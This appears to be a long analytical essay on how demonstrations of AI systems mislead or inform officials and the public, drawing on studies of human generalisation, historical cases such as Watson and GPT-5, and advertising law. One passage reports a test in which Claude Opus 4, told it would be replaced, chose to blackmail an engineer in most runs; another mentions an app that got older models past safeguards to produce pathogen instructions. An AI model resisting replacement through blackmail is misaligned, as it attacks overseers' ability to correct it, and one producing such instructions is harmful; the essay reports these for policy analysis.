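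Suppose the probability of skill B is initially 30%, and skill A appears 90% of the time when B is present. People mostly acquire the two skills together, so among them A might appear only 20% of the time without B. Seeing A in a person then raises the probability of B to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. In an AI with uneven capabilities, A might appear 80% of the time without B, so seeing A raises the probability of B only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or 33%.

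| How skills are connected | Belief in B at first | After A succeeds | After A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in people | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| As in an uneven AI | 30% | 33% | 18% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a viewer can start with a sensible estimate, watch an honest demonstration and still go wrong by misjudging how closely the two skills are connected. Someone who applies the figures for people to the AI will be 33 points too confident after a success and 13 points too pessimistic after a failure.

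### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, named this step from one answer to another the "human generalization function". They write f for the model, x′ for the question whose answer a person sees, and x for the question whose answer the person has to predict. The belief that the model will get x right is b(x | f) at first and b(x | x′, f) after the person has seen the answer to x′. The change in belief is

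Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

In the invented example, b(x | f) is 30% and b(x | x′, f) is 66% or 33%, depending on how the viewer thinks skills are connected. Vafa and his co-authors studied how real people generalise, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, mathematics, literature and logical puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 generalisations.

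For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. For example, they would learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. This gave them more changes to study, but the full set of responses is therefore not a measure of how often people generalise in ordinary life.

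People's generalisations were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed most people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model's answer was right. By BERT's estimates, people were also more likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, people would probably change their view of a model's chemistry if it got a basic question about colours wrong, but probably not if it got the question right. This is what one would expect if people judged models as they judge other people, and it helps explain why GPT-5's trouble with the letters in "blueberry" seemed so damning.

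Some of these generalisations were wrong. One model, Llama-2 70B, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one story, then failed on an almost identical story. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

### Why a better model can do worse in use

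Vafa and colleagues point out that such errors can make a better model less useful. In their example, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but no others. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so all the answers they get are right. Users of the second see it do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assume it can do everything in between, and get wrong answers to all their single-variable questions.

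If those users ask 100 questions of each kind, they get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while users of the weaker model get 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The stronger model leaves its users worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. This is often the case in medicine or law, but seldom when someone wants ideas for a party.

To test real models, the researchers gave eight of them the same questions and compared the answers with what people would have expected. They scored each prediction as

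y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the person's confidence in the answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 describes a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than failure, and an α of 99 describes one who insists on 99% confidence. The researchers then scaled the average so that perfect foresight would score 1.

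For the relaxed user, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. For the cautious user, Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

This evidence is weaker than the calculus example. The gap between 0.392 and 0.379 is small, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. With α at 99, the score is also roughly the average doubt people would have about the wrong answers. They would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but the scaling gives it almost no credit for that. The result therefore shows that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models,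 not that a cautious person would have suffered more errors by using GPT-4.

### Judging AI by what people find difficult

A likely reason for these misjudgements is that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this idea, which they call human projection, in *Human Learning about AI*. The first of its two parts is an ordinary theory of ability, in which success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one are the most informative results. Suppose a strong pupil gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. Both usually solve easy problems, so success on one is weak evidence of which pupil solved it, but success on a hard problem is three times as likely from the strong pupil. Failure on an easy problem is four times as likely from the weak pupil, while failure on a hard one is only twice as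 likely.

The second part is an assumption about which problems an AI finds hard:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty.

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI correctly, and if λ is 1, the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

The researchers used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults got 67%, but ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

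After exclusions, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person, with a small bonus for accuracy. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' confidence fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and more than 6 points for a person. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

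The researchers then showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked again about a different, hard problem. Participants' confidence rose more after they saw ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one. The study estimates a gap of about 13 points between the hardest and easiest problems shown. Difficulty had a smaller effect after a failure, when failing an easy problem lowered confidence about 5 points more than failing a hard one. Both effects are what we would expect if people judged ChatGPT as they would a pupil.

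The participants had some reason to expect ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. In METR's measurements, for example, AI agents succeed less often at software tasks that take people longer. Human difficulty predicts AI performance in some fields but not in others, and the participants had no way of knowing that it didn't for these 414 problems. The experiment shows that people rely on human difficulty to predict AI performance, but it can't show how often those predictions fail.

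Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found a related error with general-knowledge quizzes. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and after each set estimated the score of another person or an AI. Without feedback, they expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points and an AI to beat them by 3.0. They also expected an AI's results to vary less from topic to topic than a person's, which is nearly the opposite of a jagged profile. Some participants saw the real scores after each set, and they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets. But after all 16, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above the more accurate people, although the researchers had chosen the AIs to match those people's scores.

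People also seem to project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's.

### Does more experience correct the error?

Dreyfuss and Raux also let participants learn from many results. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who should solve a further ten problems of each kind. The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which gave an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything.

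Fifty-nine participants saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw the same AI presented as a "black box" and described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice, at 55% compared with 73%.

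These groups were small, and an earlier, larger sample of 309 people gave a more mixed result. Fewer people again gave everything to the black box than to Morgan, but the black box group was no more likely to make the best choice. Many people had apparently misjudged which problems humans find hard, so the researchers labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample. A neutral presentation probably helps, but people also need to know what kinds of task they are looking at. After 60 trials, 55% of the Morgan group did choose correctly, so experience can partly overcome the tendency to project.

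A field experiment in the same paper examined failures by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that answers most questions well but sometimes misunderstands one completely. The researchers showed current and expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey's answer was useless. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers that a person would be unlikely to give, such as recommending a baby food in reply to the same question.

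The strange mistakes reduced confidence in Dewey by 80% more than the human-like ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the human-like ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey. That is about 6 and 15 people, so this difference is much less certain than the others. Watson's answer of Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities" was also a strange mistake. Such mistakes are memorable because no competent person would make them, but this doesn't make them better evidence that the system is bad at its job.

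Watching an algorithm at work can put people off even when it does well. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after seeing its results, including those who had seen it beat a human forecaster.

### What a model of jagged intelligence implies about learning by trial

A sceptical viewer might ignore demonstrations and try the system out. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses an economic model to work out when that is enough. He imagines all tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known point on either side. If those points are at a and b, the expected squared error for a task at x is

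(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Users know roughly how good the AI is on average, but they can't see where the gaps are.

Gans compares such an AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would accept the bridge based on the engineer's 5-metre average, but should refuse it based on the 6.8-metre average they would experience. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the AI's known points are scattered at random with an average gap of g, a user's task falls in a gap of average length 2g. The average error is then g/3, twice the error measured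 with a benchmark that has one question per gap.

A larger model has more known points, so the spans between them are shorter. If the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the long ones still make up 80% of the distance, so the bridge is as uneven as before. But the average span a person is standing on is now 3.4 metres, and even the longest is under the 6-metre limit. Unevenness can therefore persist but stop mattering, as Pueyo argued, provided the user's needs stay the same, though someone who then attempts more dangerous work will meet the gaps again.

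Even when using the AI for everything would be a mistake, users who could see the gaps would benefit from it, because they could keep to the short spans. In practice they have to find the gaps by trying tasks and checking the answers, and they learn only about similar tasks from each trial. Gans derives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of well-chosen trials. The limit falls quickly if tasks differ in only one respect and very slowly if they differ in many. Under one of his assumptions about how irregular the AI's skills are, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many trials when tasks differ in one respect and about 2,000 times as many when they differ in ten. He calls this a "speed limit", though strictly it is a guarantee that a systematic tester will learn at least that fast, and some people may learn faster.

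On this account, a clerk who uses an AI for one kind of form could soon learn when to trust it, but a legislator who tries a chatbot on a speech, a recipe and a question about tax law would learn very little about AI in general. People can misjudge AI even on tasks whose results they could easily check. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, such as naming another word for "enjoy".

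People who learn by trial can also fall into what Gans calls an "abstention trap". After seeing an AI fail at a task, they stop using it for that task and so get no further evidence about it. If the next version can do the task, they won't notice unless they deliberately try again or see an improvement on something similar. The same could happen to a peer who watched Ai-Da break down in 2022 and never tried ChatGPT. Gans's proof covers an idealised case in which a new version is never worse than the old one at any task and trials reveal nothing about distant tasks. His model contains no data on real users, so it can't be used to estimate how many people are in the trap.

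### What is known about officials

Officials may generalise better than the public, because they have staff and can question experts, or worse, because companies choose much of what they see. The best-known experiment on legislators and AI does not show which. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages, all of which included an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or competition with China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the think tank.

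The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on the material and who registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information increased it by about as much. In both parties, messages about social and ethical questions attracted as much interest as those about the economy and international competition. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed laws on AI, but also if their legislature had more staff and resources, so those who most needed information were not always the easiest to reach.

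This was a large randomised experiment on real legislators, which is rare. It shows that a single vivid case can attract their attention as effectively as a fact sheet, and a demonstration is usually a vivid case. But the experiment measured clicks, so it could not establish whether the stories left legislators, or the assistants who read their email, better or worse informed.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT is an obvious explanation, but the survey can't separate its effect from those of other events that year,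 including the publicity around GPT-4. The survey also measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether officials' understanding of AI had become more accurate. 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

More recent studies address related questions but do not test how people generalise from one AI performance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on the danger that advanced AI might destroy humanity. The median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The shift was large, but the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and nobody can yet check the estimates. The audience also heard a talk rather than watching an AI perform.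 *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment on whether articles that use human terms for AI change readers' views.

No published study appears to have tested whether policymakers are right about AI as often as their confidence implies, either before or after a demonstration. The best guess, inferred from studies of other groups, is that they make the same errors as other people. The consultants in the 2023 experiment were skilled professionals and still followed GPT-4's wrong answers. Judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people seems to come from unfamiliarity with AI, which many officials report.

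It would be practical to test how legislators generalise from one AI performance. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had met about 75 members of a southern state legislature to brief them on real bills, providing the information at random to see how it changed their positions. A researcher could similarly show some legislators an AI system succeeding and others a failure, then ask each how likely the system was to succeed at twenty other tasks with known success rates. If the legislators were well calibrated, the system would succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which they had given a 70% chance.

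## What the cases share and whether the demonstrations did harm

The table compares the main cases. Its "Decided" column lists what officials or buyers did next, whether or not the demonstration was the reason.

| Case | Shown | Left out | Believed | Decided | How the belief held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 1954 | Sixty Russian sentences in good English | Text nobody had prepared | General translation within about five years | Government grants from 1956 | Wrong by decades |
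| ALPAC report, 1966 | Poor translations of real articles, with costs | Commercial users and other languages | Machine translation was hopeless | Little American funding for some 20 years | Wrong in the long run |
| Watson, 2011 | A quiz win over two champions | Any work with patients | It could help choose cancer treatments | Several hospitals paid for it | Mostly wrong |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Four wins in five games | Tasks without fixed rules and a score | AI would soon transform the economy | South Korean fund, Chinese plan | Partly right, but through other systems |
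| Humanoids, 2017–2026 | Prepared speech, a short walk | Physical work | Useful humanoids would come "very soon" | Honorary titles, no known programme | Not yet true of housework |
| GPT-4, 2023 | A bill, a speech, exam scores | Legal work, the comparison group | It beat nine in ten law graduates | Hearings and a licensing proposal, no law | Wrong on rank, right on rapid progress |
| GPT-5, 2025 | A modest improvement, badly presented | Gains on long tasks | Progress had stalled | No known change | Wrong within months |
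| Models without safeguards, April 2026 | Answers about violent crimes | Whether the answers would work | Regulation was urgent | No known decision | The danger is real, its size unknown |
| Mythos, May 2026 | An attack on a bank, by two members' accounts | Success rate, whether the bank was real | It could empty bank accounts | No known decision | Plausible, but untested against an actively defended bank |

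ALPAC was an evaluation, but people read too much into it, much as others did with demonstrations. Most of these cases are well known because somebody drew a doubtful conclusion from them, so they can't show how often demonstrations mislead.

### Which inferences failed

Most of the overestimates came from assuming that a skill would carry over to other tasks or settings. People generalized from a quiz to oncology, from an exam to legal practice, and from a greeting to housework. The underestimates came mostly from judging later systems by current ones, as many people did after the ALPAC report and some officials did after GPT-5. The 1954 demonstration was an exception among the overestimates, because its audience expected far too much of the next machines. GPT-5's spelling mistakes led to a different kind of underestimate, because people took failure at one small task as evidence about all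 the others.

Suspicious viewers often wonder first how many failed attempts the presenter has hidden. None of these cases is known to have depended on hidden failures, although the members who watched Mythos had no way to rule them out.

How heavily a demonstration was staged is also a poor guide to the harm it did, and a ban on faked demonstrations would have prevented few of the errors in these cases. The humanoids gave the most heavily scripted performances, and officials did very little as a result. Watson and AlphaGo won genuine contests, yet the largest identifiable waste of money followed Watson's victory. OpenAI's material in 2023 was real but selected, and the members who questioned the unprotected models in April 2026 typed whatever they liked. In 1954 IBM disclosed that the linguists wrote the sentences first, but this did little to restrain the predictions.

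### How strong the evidence of influence is

The best evidence that a demonstration influenced a decision comes from South Korea, where the president herself named AlphaGo. But the match affected the fund's timing more than the decision to invest. The evidence from China is weaker because it rests on what two advisers said afterwards.

The link is fairly direct for Watson too, because hospitals bought a product that carried the system's name and the reputation it had won on television. But a purchase is weaker evidence of influence than a stated reason, and IBM's sales effort probably mattered as well.

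Members of Congress said that the 2026 sessions had affected them, and Garbarino used the bank story to argue for giving federal agencies access to such models. But no vote or order is known to have resulted from either session. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the administration's turn towards oversight to that spring, when new models proved able to hack into networks. Lieu wrote that the government imposed the June export controls after concluding that the models' guardrails were too weak. Both accounts attribute the policy changes to what the models could do, which officials could learn from tests and from the companies.

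News of a dangerous model may have been enough to alarm some members of Congress. In an article reproduced by Rep. Min's office, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". The article gives as background that a developer had restricted its model because of the model's apparent hacking ability.

In the other cases, there is little evidence beyond timing that the demonstrations influenced policy, and sometimes the policy decision came first. For example, the European Parliament voted on electronic persons, and the White House turned away from AI safety testing, before the performances that might seem to explain those decisions.

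If demonstrations rarely determined decisions, they can't have done much harm by causing bad ones. The clearest loss is the money that MD Anderson spent on Watson. The research lost during the decades of low funding after ALPAC may have been a greater loss, but that followed an evaluation, not a demonstration. In the remaining cases it is hard to identify any damage beyond mistaken beliefs. The lack of evidence that demonstrations determined decisions also weakens the case for them, because their supporters can't credit them with good decisions.

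### The case for demonstrations

Supporters of demonstrations argue that officials ignore papers and charts but act on what they have seen. CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, has given more than 100 briefings built around live software. It calls this kind of evidence "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand".

In May 2025 the group showed legislative staff in Sacramento a clone of the voice and image of Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly. In Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, Lowenthal calls the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, the information security chief for Arizona's secretary of state, showed the group's material to election officials in the state's 15 counties. He said more people now told him they really understood the problem, and explained, "If I make a deepfake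 of you, that changes you."

This is a good use of a demonstration. Lowenthal could judge for himself whether the clone sounded like him and, as with Blumenthal's cloned voice in the Senate, one example was enough to show that a voice could be cloned. It is less clear that officials would have ignored the problem without the demonstration, since Montana had become the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes that month.

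CivAI's demonstrations on biological weapons are harder to judge. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI showed the app privately about two dozen times in Washington. According to one of CivAI's founders, senior staff at a congressional office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such behaviour.

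A single counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens, and the staff could not easily have found one themselves. But companies had since strengthened the safeguards on their newer models, so the lobbyists could have been right about those. The staff also could not tell whether the instructions would work. CivAI said that independent biologists had found the steps "by and large correct", while in Anthropic's trials Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the company's threshold for danger. Both findings could be true, because a novice with correct instructions can still fail in the laboratory.

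Some researchers design tests with policymakers in mind. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional situation in which engineers were about to replace it and one of them was having an affair. Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" because it left the model two real options, to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail. In most runs it chose blackmail. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test is sound evidence that the model was capable of blackmail. A listener who remembers only the story may also draw conclusions about how often the model would try it in actual use, but the test provides almost no evidence of that.

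The wider argument for such work is that policymakers pay too little attention. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist but go unused because policymakers are mostly unaware of the problem. In June 2026 Amodei saw "increased openness to taking action" among policymakers but thought their early steps were at least a year behind the technology. He runs a company that would be subject to the rules he discusses, so his account is not neutral.

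Even if attention is scarce, demonstrations may not produce the right kind. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) describes a February event at which teams from 14 universities let congressional staff try tools that designed viruses and faked voices. The organisers were "confident" that it would help motivate legislation, but they wrote this two days afterwards. In September 2026, demonstrations on Capitol Hill alarmed members of both parties about AI's ability to search commercial databases for personal details, according to a Politico summary reposted by JamesWNeal (2026). CivAI's *Press* page lists the story as coverage of its own work. These accounts report alarm and interest, but none reports a test of whether the audience could judge AI more accurately afterwards.

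### Does policy swing with each release?

Critics worry that officials who judge AI progress by impressive releases will also judge it by disappointing ones. A year before GPT-5, Leicht (2024) argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a pause in progress could be dangerous because officials would relax, face industry pressure to cut safeguards, and stop trusting the people who had warned them.

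Meanwhile computing power keeps getting cheaper, so progress can be sudden when it resumes. More people and companies also rely on AI by then, so a new system's faults do more damage. Leicht advised advocates to hedge their predictions and mention that progress might plateau. He advised governments to build up regulators' expertise, access and tools, which would be useful whether progress was fast or slow.

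The reaction to GPT-5 fits the first part of this argument, even though AI had not reached a plateau. The disappointing launch led two White House advisers to treat earlier warnings as refuted, but this doesn't show that policy changed. When the administration did change course in 2026, it was responding to a hacking ability that independent testers had also measured. Officials' statements have followed the releases more closely than their decisions have.

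Leicht's later essay *Seductive Salience* extends the warning to public attention in general. Once an AI issue becomes prominent, he argues, politicians attach it to whatever they are already fighting about, and the merits of a policy matter less. Raising attention therefore makes outcomes more variable without necessarily making them better. Attention works well for blocking a proposal, because opponents need only agree that they dislike it, and some measures, such as large-scale redistribution, can't pass without public attention. But he would keep subjects that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, out of public debate for as long as possible.

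Leicht admits that this delays the public's say and that the objection troubles him. Closed demonstrations such as the Mythos session inform legislators without starting a public fight, but outsiders can't check what happened, which is a serious drawback. After the Mythos session, the stories grew as people repeated them.

Demonstrations of failure call for special care because they can go out of date quickly, as Karnofsky (2025) shows in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*. In 2016 a contest offered a prize to any program that could reliably work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The best entrants barely beat chance. Programs reached 90% by 2019, and in 2022 a model scored 96.1% on a harder version designed to exclude shortcuts, above the human score of 94%. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI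 would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029, and he conceded three months later. An entrepreneur offered $10,000 for a language model that could do a reasoning task he had designed, and someone claimed the money in two days.

Karnofsky concludes that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, and that governments may act too late if they wait until a risk is well understood. He acknowledges that benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities. For example, the best-known comparison of AI and people at recognising images relied on two human annotators and on well-lit pictures with an obvious subject. Still, his examples show that a success is more lasting evidence than a failure. Once a system has done a task, people know that AI can do it, at least under those conditions. A failure may show only what the current model can't do, so a legislator who still relies on it two years later will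 probably be out of date.

### Who underestimated AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, tested forecasts against 18 months of results and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who took what the leaders predicted within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. These results weaken the case for discounting whatever AI companies claim, which is the obvious defence if demonstrations mostly cause overestimates.

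| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
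| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, but he had given only a 7% chance of success on the last by December 2027. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

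One of the mistakes Todd admits to also explains why a demonstration can hide progress. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who expects two more points each period would predict 10% three periods after the 4% score, but the score will be 32% if it keeps doubling. If a presenter tried one such task live in each of the five periods, the system would have a 98% chance of failing the first and a 68% chance of failing the last. An audience could easily watch five failures in a row while the success rate rose sixteenfold.

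Todd's record covers only a short period, and he has a stake in the result because he argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Most of the large misses concern benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters were therefore much worse at predicting AI's best skills than at predicting how soon those skills would change the whole economy.

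AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd. By August it had graded five of the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true on time. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five hand-picked predictions are a tiny sample. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The two records are compatible if the most famous predictions gave dates that were too early and the typical forecast gave one that was too late.

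Overclaiming is therefore the main danger for some decisions but not for others. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know what it can do now with the hospital's own patients and records, and Todd's figures are no reason to trust a sales demonstration. A legislature writing rules that will take effect in two years has to estimate what later systems will do, and recently a general habit of discounting AI would have made its estimates worse. In 2023, the same person could have made both mistakes by overrating GPT-4 as a lawyer and greatly underrating the mathematics AI would do by 2026.

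During the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin described it as an AI that could "break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he wished he hadn't, because finding serious flaws doesn't prove that a model can combine them into a break-in, and iPhones are especially hard to attack. He still defended the general warning. Security fixes to Firefox had risen from 25 in January to 423 in April, and he argued that AI's hacking ability mattered more than how far Mythos was ahead of other models. An official who dismissed his whole warning because of that one exaggeration would have been poorly prepared for the British institute's results in December.

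## What the presenter of a demonstration should disclose

American law on misleading demonstrations is mainly advertising law. It forbids sellers from faking proof that a product works, and regulators have recently brought similar cases over false claims about AI. But these rules protect buyers and investors, and a company that briefs legislators has few comparable duties. Committees could fill much of that gap by asking each presenter for one page of facts.

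### The Colgate-Palmolive ruling

Around 1960, television commercials for Palmolive Rapid Shave showed the shaving cream being spread on what looked like sandpaper and a razor immediately shaving off the grit. The surface was plexiglass with sand stuck to it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1963) noted that coarse sandpaper had to soak for an hour before it could be shaved. Colgate, the manufacturer, explained that real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television.

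The claim about the cream was therefore false, at least about its speed. It was harder to decide whether the prop would still be deceptive if the cream could do everything the commercial showed, but a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965) that it would. Viewers would believe that the cream could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had proved it, and that they were watching the experiment. The last belief was false however good the cream was. The Court compared the commercial to an invented endorsement from a testing laboratory. Even if the product deserves the endorsement, the seller has falsely told buyers that they have more than his word to rely on.

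The Court still allowed props. An advertiser may film mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, but may not invite viewers to judge the ice cream's texture by the potato. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, had at first forbidden Colgate almost any undisclosed mock-up. The final order, which the Court upheld, applied only when the company presented a demonstration as actual proof of a selling point and used an undisclosed prop in it. Colgate could comply by disclosing the prop or by no longer presenting the scene as proof.

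Justice Harlan, dissenting in part, thought it mattered only whether the picture on the screen gave an accurate impression of the product. His view has some appeal for AI, because a clear re-enactment of something a system really does could inform people better than a slow and messy original. But the audience would have to trust the presenter about what the system really does, and a demonstration is supposed to remove the need for that trust. On the majority's reasoning, a company could show an AI model robbing a mock bank as long as it told the audience that the bank wasn't real.

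The ruling is about substituted props, so it doesn't cover a real success picked from ten attempts. The closest existing rule on selection concerns customer testimonials. If an advertisement features someone who lost far more weight than most users do, the FTC's guides call for a clear statement of what users generally achieve. Until 2009, advertisers could instead write "results not typical". The FTC withdrew that option after its research found that many readers still expected similar results.

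### Tesla's self-driving video and Google's Gemini video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through Californian streets. The opening text said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the car was not driving itself with technology Tesla had deployed, and that the customers' system could not stop at a red light, although the car in the video did.

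Elluswamy also testified that the car had made mistakes and hit a fence on test runs along the route, as Fortune (2023) reported. Tesla had mentioned none of this. He said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", and Tesla could fairly have put that description on the screen. He was testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Tesla settled the lawsuit in 2024, so the case produced no ruling on whether the video was deceptive.

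California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla's product names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge who heard the case wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years.

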